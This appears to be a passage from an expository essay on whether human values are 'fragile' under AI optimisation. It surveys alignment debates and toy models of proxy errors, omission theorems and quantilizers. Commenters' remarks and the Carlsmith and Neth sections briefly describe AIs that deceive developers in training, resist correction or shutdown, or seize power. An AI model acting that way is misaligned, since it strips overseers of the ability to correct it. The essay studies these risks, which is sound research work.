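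Both knew about *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them but a person would not. Shah blamed the data, because networks that learn only from labelled pictures pick up patterns that predict the labels, which may not be the patterns people care about. He expected a system with far richer data, including touch, sound and interaction with objects, to learn roughly the human concept of a tree.

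Wentworth accepted this about trees but didn't expect it to carry over to values. He also noted that people can't write down the correct concept of value, so they have no obvious way to distinguish a system that has learned it from one that has learned something similar. Shah was also more cautious about values than about trees. He didn't know what a dataset for teaching values would look like, partly because he wasn't sure what people value.

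They turned out to be answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, and he said he had never claimed that anyone could verify it. Wentworth thought a method nobody can verify is "completely useless for AI safety". When another commenter objected that the aim is to save the world, whether or not anyone verifies the method, Wentworth compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge. In that comparison, an assistant might report that millions of earlier bridges stood up and that a scaled-up version of a standard design probably would too, but a safety engineer would still want to run simulations before building it.

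The comparison is a good reason not to stake everything on Shah's prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, since an unverified bridge may be sound. Shah's kind of evidence is relevant to what share of small errors would be catastrophic, though without verification that share remains unknown. The lack of verification matters much more when deciding whether to give a system irreversible control of the future. Wentworth himself didn't think success was impossible, and in a later post, *Alignment By Default*, he gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would turn out aligned if researchers carried on with deep learning as before.

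Shah also conceded that if developers froze an AI's learned idea of human values and then greatly increased its abilities, the result was "reasonably likely to go badly", though he expected that in practice the AI would keep learning. He preferred AIs that try to help people over AIs that optimise a guess at human values. A personal assistant, for example, can help an employer without knowing all of the employer's values. Wentworth doubted that this approach avoided the difficulty, since an AI would still need to understand what it means for a person to want something.

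### Time to correct mistakes

Grace's second complaint in 2019, about sudden takeover, matters because a mistake doesn't have to be small if people can fix it. She wrote that if AI gradually becomes a large part of the world's systems and people can still modify or replace it, the outcome depends on "the speed of correction vs. the speed of AI influence growing".

For example, suppose AIs make 1 percent of the world's important decisions and their share doubles every year. They will be making most of those decisions within six years. If developers halve the remaining error in the AIs' values every year, a sixty-fourth of it will be left by then. If each halving takes three years, a quarter will be left. Grace argues that how much error remains is an empirical question about rates, and that showing the original values were imperfect does not answer it. She had seen little analysis of the question.

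She added that the world is already full of agents whose aims don't match broad human values, including corporations, political movements and some strange individuals. Laws and social pressure restrain most of them, and people adjust those rules when they fail. She found the current situation fairly alarming but didn't think it was obvious that imperfect AI would make it worse. If AI locked in its values before people had finished correcting them, those values might already be good enough to produce a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one possible.

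One commenter thought that laws work on today's powerful actors only because none of them is much stronger than all the others. No government, for example, has managed to eliminate dissent. An AI more powerful than most other actors combined would be different, even if it gained that power slowly, through steps that each seemed worthwhile. Another commenter argued that Grace's reasoning fails for an AI that deceives its developers. Such an AI behaves well in training whatever its values are, so training no longer keeps those values close to human ones. It may also try to prevent correction, and gradual progress helps only if people can see what needs correcting.

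Grace has remained worried about AI despite these arguments. In the 2023 interview, she recalled having once roughly estimated a 19 percent chance that AI would destroy the world, and said her estimate might have risen since.

### Error tolerance without perfect values

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, published in November 2025, makes the case more confidently. In it, the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote that he was "fairly convinced", though not fully, that developers were already getting AIs to try to do what people intend. He described the AIs he saw as "really nice and somewhat naive", whereas the classic story is that optimising a stand-in for human values should give AIs goals that people don't share. Like Grace's portraits, this is evidence about how systems usually behave, but it doesn't show what they would do if they could search every possible future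 for the one they rated highest.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (late 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a different kind of tolerance for error. He accepts for the sake of argument that if an AI optimises the long-term future extremely hard for values that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless, unless the AI puts significant weight on something that *is* exactly right. But he denies that anyone needs to build an AI fit to rule the universe. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely, which means refusing any plan that involves seizing power or resisting shutdown.

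Carlsmith argues that such an AI could have quite strange values, as long as it rejects dangerous actions in the situations it actually encounters. He compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough for everyday use even though adversarial examples can fool it. In a talk that December, he said he knew of no argument that this kind of obedience is fragile comparable to the argument that value is fragile.

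This makes Grace's claim about small errors less important to safety but doesn't show that it is true. If Carlsmith is right, people can keep correcting an AI whose long-term values would be disastrous under extreme optimisation. He doesn't think the plan is safe by ordinary standards, since an AI that refuses one route to power might find another that its scruples don't cover. It seems "extremely dangerous" to him to rely on AIs with alien drives to turn down power when they are smarter than people. If developers have to do it, he wants them to move on quickly to something better.

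## The case that fragility depends on the kind of change

A vase may survive a change of temperature but not a fall, and falling onto carpet is different from falling onto stone. The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar point about human values in a review of Grace's 2019 post. He called fragility a "sensitivity measure", meaning that it describes how much the value of the final outcome varies when the starting point changes. On this view, we can't say whether value is fragile without specifying what changes, by how much, and what happens next. Turner called the last part the *dynamics*, which include how an agent makes decisions, how hard it optimises and what the society around it is like.

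### What happens after the change

Turner thought the usual argument skipped a step. A slightly wrong description of a good future doesn't ruin anything until someone gives it to a machine that maximises it. People who expect one such machine to take over quickly will say that value is fragile, while those who expect a slow spread of many AI services, with tolerable incentives, will say it isn't. The two groups could agree completely about how wrong the values are and still misunderstand each other, because they disagree about how events will unfold.

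Turner also distinguished changing a maximiser's value function from changing the training of an AI that is learning values. Removing boredom from a finished value function produces a mind that is never bored. But if you remove some examples of boredom from an AI's training, its boredom might be weaker, distorted or unchanged, since the AI could learn the same thing from the remaining examples. Yudkowsky's thought experiments involve the first kind of change and Grace's argument about faces involves the second, so they don't directly contradict each other.

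Turner's real-world example was recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. He imagined a society that was already good at managing the effects of machine learning when these systems arrived. People there might have given up less of their attention, so the same flaws in training would have done less harm.

He also praised a comment by Steve Byrnes, who suggested that an AI that understood and respected people's desire for control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct its other mistakes even if it became powerful very quickly. That respect might be the most dangerous value to delete from such an AI, because it lets people correct the other errors.

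Turner proposed replacing the original question with three narrower ones. Under a fixed optimisation method, which changes is value fragile to? For a fixed set of changes, which dynamics are unusually robust? And what kinds of system will people build if nobody intervenes? The thought experiment about boredom helps answer the first question, but not the other two.

### How hard the agent optimises

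A *quantilizer* is an agent designed to optimise less hard. It ranks its possible actions and picks one at random from a top fraction, say the best 1 percent. Cross and colleagues suggest such designs as an alternative to maximisers. Suppose one action in a million is disastrous but gets the top score by mistake. A maximiser takes it every time, while a quantilizer choosing from the top 1 percent takes it one time in 10,000. This protects well against rare mistakes, but it helps much less if the agent overrates a whole class of futures, such as repetitive ones, because actions leading to them could fill the top 1 percent.

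Another way to optimise less is to stop early. Neth describes "chill optimization", in which people let a system pursue their best proxy, stop it when true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. In his example with happiness and beauty, an agent that ignores beauty and never stops ends up with 64 percent of the best available value. Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, and the agent uses up all the spare resources before taking any from beauty. Happiness rises to about 3.6, and if the agent stops there, the world has 99 percent of the best value, even though the agent still ignores beauty. Neth warns that people may not notice when true value is falling, and that an AI might not let them switch it off.

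The environment's dynamics can also make a small error in the reward function more harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a final goal or stay at an earlier state that is useful only as a step towards it. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and each cycle takes 1,000 days, so the best plan averages about 1 a day. If the agent's reward function mistakenly gives 50 a day for staying at the intermediate state, the agent will stay there for ever and never reach the goal.

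The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but 50 times what the best plan earns in a day. Turner mentions a version of the 2ε limit that applies to each time step. Here ε is 50, so the limit allows a loss of up to 100 a day. The best plan earns only about 1 a day, so the limit offers no protection. This error gives weight to something that should have none, so it is neither a deletion nor an ordinary weight change.

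The effect of a change also depends on whether an agent maximises a value or uses it to rule out actions. Carlsmith points out that an honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. An agent with a slightly wrong concept of honesty could reject nearly the same actions as one with the right concept, though the "maximally honest" action might be quite different for each. Even then, he argues, the difference need not involve seizing power.

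### Choosing a measure of distance

Wentworth agreed with most of Turner's review but wanted to focus on distance instead of dynamics, asking which ways of measuring the distance between two value functions make human value fragile. Two functions can be close by one measure and far apart by another, as in the household budget example.

| Measure | Outings weigh 10% less | Outings deleted | Food deleted |
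|---|---|---|---|
| Components altered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reduction in that component's weight | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest error in the score of any budget | 3.7 | 37 | 112 |
| True value lost, out of 140 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 56 |

Counting altered components makes all three errors look equally small. The percentage reduction in weight distinguishes the weight change from the deletions, but it is the same for a month without outings as for a month without food. Only the largest error in any budget's score ranks the three errors correctly.

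The models of Cross and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. In the simplest model, a value function is close to the human one if the two agree about most states of the world. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with people about the other three settings but gives the crash the highest score, so it is right about 75 percent of the settings and causes a crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and an agent could be right about over 99.9999 percent of them and still choose a crash.

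A tradeoff proxy keeps every component, so an agent with one can at worst choose the lowest-valued outcome on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no component can increase unless another decreases. For the household, the worst such outcome is spending all $1,400 on outings, which retains 27 percent of the best value. The worst case therefore depends on which outcomes are possible as well as on what the agent cares about.

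Jenner and Treutlein's theorem assumes closeness on every possible state, which does rule out the worst cases. But in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, Cross argues that nobody could feasibly guarantee such closeness, because a large difference on even a tiny set of states would violate it.

### Whether dynamics can be left out

Wentworth wanted to leave dynamics out because he thought people could answer the question of fragility once and reuse the answer. Once they knew which distance measures make value fragile, they could ask which measure applies to each scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant measure probably depends on what that AI treats as similar. If many AI-run companies gradually take over, futures with similar profits might count as close.

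Turner wasn't sure this could work, because the effect of a change seems to depend on what happens next. Wentworth suggested treating dynamics as a limit on which states of the world are reachable. The question would then be whether the reachable state that scores highest on the wrong value function is also nearly the best according to the right one. Turner said this was basically what he'd had in mind, though he hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

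Wentworth's approach still focuses on how accurate an AI's values need to be, and by what measure, while Turner's also covers what kind of agent or society could tolerate the remaining errors. A quantilizer and a maximiser may be able to reach the same states, but only the maximiser always chooses the highest-scoring one, so a list of reachable states doesn't fully describe the dynamics.

Wentworth also sketched a toy model of what an answer might look like. Imagine the best possible world as the top of a hill that slopes gently in some directions and steeply in others. Near the top, the value lost is approximately

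½ × (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where each *d* is how far the chosen world lies from the best one in a particular direction, and each λ is how sharply the hill curves downwards that way. If an error can move the world only in directions where λ is close to zero, it does little harm. If it moves the world in a direction where λ is large, even a short distance can be costly.

The household's value function is also steeper in some directions than others. Starting from the best budget, moving $50 from food to heating lowers the value by 0.11 points. Moving $50 from outings to food lowers it by 0.46 points, about four times as much, because outings had only $100.

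Wentworth said the model had a "very long list of problems". One is that the approximation works only near the best budget. It describes the effects of slightly wrong weights well, but deleting food moves $900, which is too large a change for the approximation to be reliable.

### Carlsmith's definitions

In 2024, Carlsmith tried to state the fragility thesis more precisely. He considered two agents whose values would still differ slightly after each had thought them through. He defined *value fragility* as the claim that a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little according to the other's. This definition specifies how hard the agent optimises but not what counts as a slight difference.

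Carlsmith separated this from the claim that agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps many starting points lead to the same values, so an initial error could disappear before it did harm. Or perhaps the differences persist, but each agent would be happy with the other's future. We should expect small differences in psychology to lead to futures that the agents would find nearly worthless only if both claims hold. Carlsmith's best guess was that the claim about reflection is false on the most natural ways of understanding reflection.

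He also gave cases where value fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a future run by an agent that wants as many as possible, though the reverse isn't true. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer. An agent that cares about other agents' values for their own sake may leave them with a future they like, so adding one component can sometimes make up for errors in the rest.

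Carlsmith worried that the example of paperclip maximisers makes value seem more fragile than it is. Paperclips, he wrote, are "quite a bit more than 'slightly' different" from human values, and even a mild effort to make them produces almost nothing that people want. He suggested imagining an AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty instead. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before it behaved very differently from one with the right concepts. In general, the closer two sets of values are, the more optimisation it should take before their consequences differ greatly.

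Having several powerful agents might also change the outcome. Carlsmith noticed that many people find this reassuring even if none of the agents has the right values, but he hadn't found a strong argument for that view. The agents might divide up the universe and fill their shares with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. One reader replied that today's majority usually leaves even a selfish individual some freedom and resources, and hoped that AIs would do the same for people.

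### How big a change is losing boredom?

If a mind with 100 values loses boredom, it still has the other 99, so the error is small when measured by the number of values changed. But the weight of boredom has fallen by 100 percent, which is the largest proportional reduction possible unless the mind starts to like repetition for its own sake.

People and a mind that lacks boredom would give similar scores to futures with little repetition, but very different scores to one that repeats the best experience a million times. The missing boredom might hardly matter if the mind could choose only among fairly varied lives. But if it can rebuild everything within reach, it will choose the future on which it and people disagree most.

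### What the earlier positions can reply

A defender of Yudkowsky can accept Turner's framework and specify that the change deletes an essential component, the agent is powerful enough to get whatever it wants, and nobody can correct it later. Turner also supports Yudkowsky's wider claim with an argument that doesn't depend on AI. Making the universe even fairly good takes resources, and most goals are better served by using those resources for something else. So if nothing steers the future towards human values, it will probably contain little that people value. This argument supports pessimism about agents with alien goals, but an agent with slightly wrong weights would still steer towards everything people care about.

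The defender could also say that near misses aren't the main danger. In a recent comment quoted by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis because current technology is unlikely to produce "that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music and freedom. He expects parts of an AI's value function to be roughly right in training, but to reach their maximum somewhere very different from where people hoped. That would be closer to a definition error than a deletion.

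Grace's defenders can point out that she had already described both the change (the errors left after an AI learns from many examples) and the dynamics (a world where people can keep correcting it). Turner agreed with her that fragility alone doesn't show that aligning AI is hard. Wentworth's question is harder for them to answer, because values that people judge close to their own may not be close by the measure that matters for the AI's choices. They can reply that people don't need a perfect match if the AI optimises mildly or remains open to correction, but then their optimism depends on those dynamics as well as on how well the AI has learned.

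## Removing a component and shrinking its weight compared

Deleting a component sets its weight to zero, so a deletion seems to be just a very large weight change. If so, Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would differ only in degree from a mind that gets bored 10 percent less easily than people do. A small model can test this idea, using numbers invented for illustration rather than measurements of what people value.

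### Ten components and one budget

Suppose an agent has one unit of resources to divide among ten components, and x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts they get. Each component has a true weight of 0.1. True value is the product of the amounts, with the weights as exponents:

V = x₁^0.1 × x₂^0.1 × … × x₁₀^0.1

If any amount is zero, the product is zero, so all ten components are essential. The agent uses the same formula with its own weights, v₁ to v₁₀, which also add up to 1. Its retained share follows in four steps:

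1. The split that maximises a product also maximises its logarithm, so the agent maximises v₁ ln x₁ + … + v₁₀ ln x₁₀.
2. A sliver of extra resources for component i raises this sum at the rate vᵢ/xᵢ. At the agent's favourite split all ten rates are equal, since otherwise it could gain by moving resources to the component with the highest rate.
3. Each xᵢ is therefore proportional to vᵢ. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, so xᵢ = vᵢ, and the agent spends on each component exactly the weight it gives it.
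4. An agent with the true weights would spend xᵢ = wᵢ. Dividing the true value of the first split by the true value of the second gives

retained share = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ))

In the table, whenever a single weight falls, the other nine rise equally to use up the resources it frees.

| The agent's error | Retained share |
|---|---|
| One weight cut by 10% | 99.9% |
| Five weights up 20%, five down 20% | 98% |
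| One weight cut tenfold | 87% |
| One weight cut a hundredfold | 69% |
| One weight cut a thousandfold | 55% |
| One weight cut a millionfold | 28% |
| One component deleted | 0% |

A weight has to fall about 2,600-fold before the retained share of value drops below one half. Each further tenfold cut removes about a fifth of the remaining value, so the share keeps falling towards zero but reaches it only when the component is deleted. A thousandfold cut removes 99.9 percent of the weight, but deleting the remaining 0.1 percent destroys more value than that cut did.

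### Why the curve is flat at one end and steep at the other

Write each of the agent's weights as vᵢ = wᵢ(1 + eᵢ), so that eᵢ is the proportional error. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the errors cancel on average: Σ wᵢeᵢ = 0. For small errors, ln(1 + e) is about e − e²/2. The e terms cancel in the sum, which leaves

share lost ≈ ½ Σ wᵢeᵢ²

With every weight off by 20 percent, this is ½ × 0.04, or 2 percent. With every weight off by 10 percent, it is 0.5 percent, so halving the errors quarters the loss. As with the household's best budget, the last bit of resources adds the same value wherever it goes, so moving a little loses almost nothing. The loss builds up only as the split becomes lopsided.

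Near zero, by contrast, small changes have large effects, because the benefit of a little more of component i is proportional to wᵢ/xᵢ, which grows without limit as xᵢ shrinks. Giving a deleted component one ten-thousandth of the budget raises the retained share from zero to 55 percent, and adding the remaining 99.9 percent of its proper amount recovers the other 45 percent.

### How much lower is "much lower"?

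In the model, if novelty were one of the ten components and MIRI's aliens with "much lower" boredom gave it a tenth of its proper weight, they would build a future worth 87 percent of the best one. The weight would have to be about 26 billion times smaller than the proper one to reduce that to 10 percent.

But boredom may govern how repeats of other goods add up, rather than being a good that competes with them for resources. In that case the numbers come out differently. Suppose people score *t* hours of an experience as its quality times *t*^(1−b), where *b* measures boredom. If *b* is zero, the thousandth hour is as good as the first. Say *b* is 0.5 and people can divide their time among one experience of quality 100 and a million others of quality 90. The best plan gives each experience time in proportion to its quality raised to the power 1/b. This spreads the time widely unless boredom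 is very weak, in which case most of it goes to the favourite.

Aliens with a tenth of human boredom lose almost nothing by human standards. Those with a fiftieth spend 4 percent of their time on their favourite experience and retain 98 percent of the value. Those with a hundredth spend 99.9 percent of their time on it and retain 3 percent. MIRI's prediction is right only for the aliens with a hundredth of human boredom, who still have some boredom left.

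The collapse can therefore happen well before a weight reaches zero, and how far the weight must fall depends on what it controls. In both versions, a 10 percent cut does almost no harm.

### Components that can replace each other

All ten components were essential because they were multiplied. If they are added instead, so that V = 0.1x₁ + … + 0.1x₁₀, every way of spending the whole budget is equally good. Deleting one component then loses no value, because the other nine are perfect substitutes for it.

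The household budget used square roots, which lie between these extremes. With V = 0.1√x₁ + … + 0.1√x₁₀, the best split gives each component a tenth of the budget, and V is 0.316. After one component is deleted, the other nine get a ninth each, and V falls to 0.300, a loss of 5 percent.

Economists have a family of functions that covers all these cases:

V = (Σ wᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one component can make up for another. At ρ = 1, the formula adds the components. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches their product, and below 0 it is even harder for one component to make up for another.

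With n equal components, the best split gives each of them 1/n, and V is also 1/n. An agent that has lost one gives the other n − 1 components 1/(n−1) each, which is worth ((n−1)/n)^(1/ρ) × 1/(n−1). Dividing this by 1/n gives, for ρ between 0 and 1,

retained share after a deletion = ((n−1)/n)^(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is zero or negative, the retained share is zero, because a single missing component makes V zero. The next table shows the effects of three errors on ten equal components when the agent has the right ρ.

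| ρ | Five weights up 20%, five down 20% | One weight cut tenfold | One component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% | 39% |
| 0 (product) | 98% | 87% | 0% |
| −1 | 99% | 87% | 0% |

How the components combine has little effect on the value lost from a weight change, even a tenfold one, but it determines how much a deletion loses, from nothing to everything. Only deleting an essential component leaves no value, but a component can be nearly essential. With ρ at 0.05, deleting one of ten components would leave 14 percent of the value. A deletion does less damage when there are more components, and with a hundred instead of ten, and ρ at 0.1, it leaves 91 percent. The formula can't show which row human values resemble, because that depends on the values themselves.

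### What the percentages assume

The sum of square roots lost 5 percent after a deletion, while the table shows a loss of 10 percent for ρ = 0.5. The two functions rank all splits in the same order, because one is the square of the other. The percentage of value lost therefore depends on the scale used to measure value, as well as on the ranking of outcomes.

The share of value lost can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Suppose true value is the product of the ten amounts without the exponents. This raises the original V to the tenth power, so the ranking and the agent's choices stay the same. But raising five weights by 20 percent and lowering the other five by 20 percent now leaves 82 percent of the value instead of 98. Cutting one weight tenfold leaves 24 percent instead of 87, and cutting it a thousandfold leaves 0.3 percent instead of 55. Doubling the resources doubles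 the value on the original scale but multiplies it by 1,024 on the new one. Choosing between the scales requires judgements about gambles, such as the coin tosses between futures that Forethought uses.

Deleting an essential component leaves no value on either scale. The loss from small errors in the weights is still proportional to the square of the error, though the multiple is about ten times larger on the second scale. The figures for cutting a weight tenfold or a thousandfold are the least reliable, and they are the ones that make MIRI's aliens look harmless in the product model.

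### Russell's remark and the omission theorem

An agent that leaves out a component may strip it for resources, which is worse than neglecting it. In a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

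Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned "often" into exact conditions. Their theorems about a robot whose proxy omits some attributes make four assumptions:

- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers.
- A single continuous constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the room it leaves.
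- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest value it can take.
- The robot changes the world gradually through possible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest level available.

If the world settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor, as in the example of the household agent that ignored outings. That may be harmless if the floor is high. The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than u.

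The condition holds if and only if the following is true for every proxy, every omitted attribute and every u: with a low enough floor for that attribute, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to u or below. The proof that compactness leads to this outcome is short:

1. Among the states worth at least u, compactness guarantees that there is one the robot likes best.
2. From that state, the robot can take a little from the omitted attribute and give it to one the proxy covers, as long as the floor is low enough to allow it.
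3. The proxy score rises, so the robot prefers the new state to every state worth at least u.
4. As the robot approaches its highest possible score, it must therefore leave all of those states behind.

Diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of the shared resource. The set is compact if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and the resource needed per additional unit of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

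In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens if the system pursues any other pair.

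The best outcome gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1 and a retained share of 71 percent. The floor of zero matters because the sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. With that floor, the example shows a real but limited loss.

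### Whether the theorem's condition is the right one

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem shows only what would happen if a floor were low enough. In his example with happiness and beauty, compactness holds, but beauty's floor of zero limits the harm.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. For example, Neth passes the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of worlds and the agent's bad choice stay the same, but the set is no longer compact.

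He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best possible world has some omitted attribute above its floor. An agent that drives all the omitted attributes to their floors then can't reach a best world. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Then an agent that fully optimises the proxy leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

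Neth's conditions also depend less on how utility is scaled. Rescaling utility can make Compactness fail even when the ranking stays the same, as the S-shaped curve shows. Actual Balance needs only a ranking, and Minimal Balance needs only the set of best worlds. But neither condition measures how much people lose. If today's world is worth 100 and the best world without a certain attribute is worth 90, Actual Balance holds even though omitting that attribute would be a mistake rather than a catastrophe.

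### Remedies and their critics

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and then combine them. In one, the robot must hold every omitted attribute at its present level. If the proxy scores the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain.

The person could also replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees little, because a wasteful robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone could react. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough, the person can keep making progress by giving it the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Progress can stop before the best state, once the leading attributes are equally sensitive.

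With both remedies together, the world reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. For example, suppose a household starts by dividing $1,400 equally among food, heating and outings. Another dollar adds 0.069 points if spent on food but only 0.023 if spent on outings. The robot holds heating fixed and moves money from outings to food until food gets $840 and outings $93. Repeating this with the most unequal pair each time brings the budget to $900 for food, $400 for heating and $100 for outings.

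The NeurIPS reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper doubted its remedies. One noted that if an omitted attribute were the height of a growing tree, a robot that had to hold it constant would need to keep cutting the tree. The same reviewer pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew that could give it to the robot directly. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about.

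Another reviewer thought the assumption that everything rises with every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and that a casual reader might read too much into the theorems. The reviewer paraphrased the main theorem as close to a claim that moving arbitrarily far can ruin utility unless it can't. The reviewer still saw value in turning intuitions into theorems, and raised the paper's score after its authors planned to simplify the model.

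A third objected that the setup assumed an agent able to do any task, which didn't exist in 2020, and questioned whether a single number could capture human preferences. That doubt also applies to every retained share in the tables above.

### A small weight in place of none

The proof of the omission theorem depends on the robot losing nothing when it takes from an omitted attribute. If the attribute has any positive weight, the robot loses something by taking from it and may stop before the attribute reaches its floor. The next table compares three examples as the weight of the neglected part falls. The neglected part is both diversity and well-being in the recommendation example, and beauty in Neth's example.

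| Weight, as a fraction of the correct one | One of ten multiplied components | Content recommendation | Happiness and beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| 1/10 | 87% | 77% | 76% |
| 1/100 | 69% | 71% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% | 64% |

The examples give similar results when the weight error is small but differ when the weight is near zero. In the product model, keeping a component at a hundredth of its proper weight preserves most of the value. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, reducing beauty's weight that far is as bad as deleting it. The agent can have any amounts x of happiness and y of beauty for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Starting from no beauty, it can gain a little by giving up a nineteenth as much happiness. It chooses some beauty only if its weight for beauty is more than a nineteenth of its weight for happiness.

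Without the floor in this example, any positive weight on beauty matters. An agent that ignores beauty will reduce it without limit, as in the theorem. With a hundredth of the proper weight, the agent stops at a true value of about 2.0, compared with 6.6 for the best state. With a thousandth, it stops at about −1.3. Each further halving of the weight lowers the true value by about one more unit, so the loss is finite for any positive weight and unlimited only when the weight is exactly zero.

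### When keeping every component is not enough

An agent can give every component some weight and still combine them wrongly. If true value is the product of the components but the agent maximises a weighted sum, it will spend its whole budget on the component it weights most, even if the weights are almost equal. The other components then get nothing, so the true value is zero. The error is in the rule for making tradeoffs, so it is neither a deletion nor a simple weight change.

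The "tradeoff proxies" that Cross and colleagues study include such cases. They prove that such a proxy can lead to any chosen point on the Pareto frontier if the possible attribute levels are bounded. In the proof, they draw a curved surface that touches the possible states only at that point, and make the agent prefer everything beyond the surface. True value can fall to its lowest possible level only with a peculiar set of options, in which some state on the frontier has no other state that is worse all round. They give a tilted rhombus as an example and call such shapes possible but not very natural.

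In one of their illustrations, people value two attributes as 2a + b, while the agent uses a + 2b. This is a large error, since it changes the rate of exchange between the attributes fourfold. How much value is lost depends on the options. If a and b must add up to at most 1, people want only a and the agent chooses only b, which retains half the value. If the squares of a and b must add up to at most 1, both choose a mixture, and the agent's choice retains 80 percent of the value.

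For small errors in a weighted sum, a guarantee holds whatever the options are. Suppose true value U is a weighted sum of scores that are never negative, and each of the agent's weights is off by at most a fraction e. Then the agent's total for any outcome, V, is also off by at most that fraction. If *b* is the best outcome and *c* is the agent's choice,

U(*c*) ≥ V(*c*)/(1 + e) ≥ V(*b*)/(1 + e) ≥ U(*b*) × (1 − e)/(1 + e)

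An agent whose weights are off by up to 10 percent retains at least 82 percent, and one whose weights are off by up to 20 percent retains at least 67 percent. Deleting a component is an error of 100 percent, for which the guaranteed minimum under the formula is zero.

Products have no such guarantee. For example, two components might have true exponents of 0.5 each, while an agent uses 0.6 and 0.4. One option offers 2 units of both components. Another offers 10²⁰ units of the first and 10⁻²⁴ of the second. People score these options at 2 and 0.01. The agent scores them at 2 and about 250, so it picks the second option and retains half a percent of the value. A 20 percent error in each exponent ruins the outcome because the agent can trade nearly all of an essential component for an astronomical amount of the other. An ordinary shared budget doesn't allow such trades. The safety of small weight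 errors therefore depends partly on which trades a powerful agent could make.

The geometry in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains why its agent stays forever in an intermediate state. The agent's possible long-run averages form a flat triangle, and the agent always chooses a corner. An error has no effect until it turns the direction of the agent's preferences past perpendicular to one edge, at which point the agent jumps to another corner. When the best plan averages a reward of about 1 a day, mistakenly assigning 0.9 a day to the intermediate state changes nothing, but assigning 1.1 makes the agent stay there forever. The guarantee for weighted sums doesn't apply because the true reward at the intermediate state is slightly negative, and no small proportional change could make it positive.

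In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) went on to ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent to make its objective safe. They studied fixed objectives that score outcomes, not actions. They proved that, under certain conditions, nearly every such objective leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold no higher than the value of the best policy chosen in complete ignorance. For a program that runs an electricity grid, that baseline is roughly how well the grid works without the program. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited abilities produces valuable outcomes.

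Marklund and colleagues measure information in bits and don't separate weights from anything else the designer has to convey. But weights alone would need few bits. Five bits can distinguish 32 numbers, enough to specify a weight to within about 12 percent anywhere in a thousandfold range, so ten weights would take 50 bits. If a safe objective needs an impractical amount of information, nearly all of it must specify the components, how they combine, and which outcomes count as having them.

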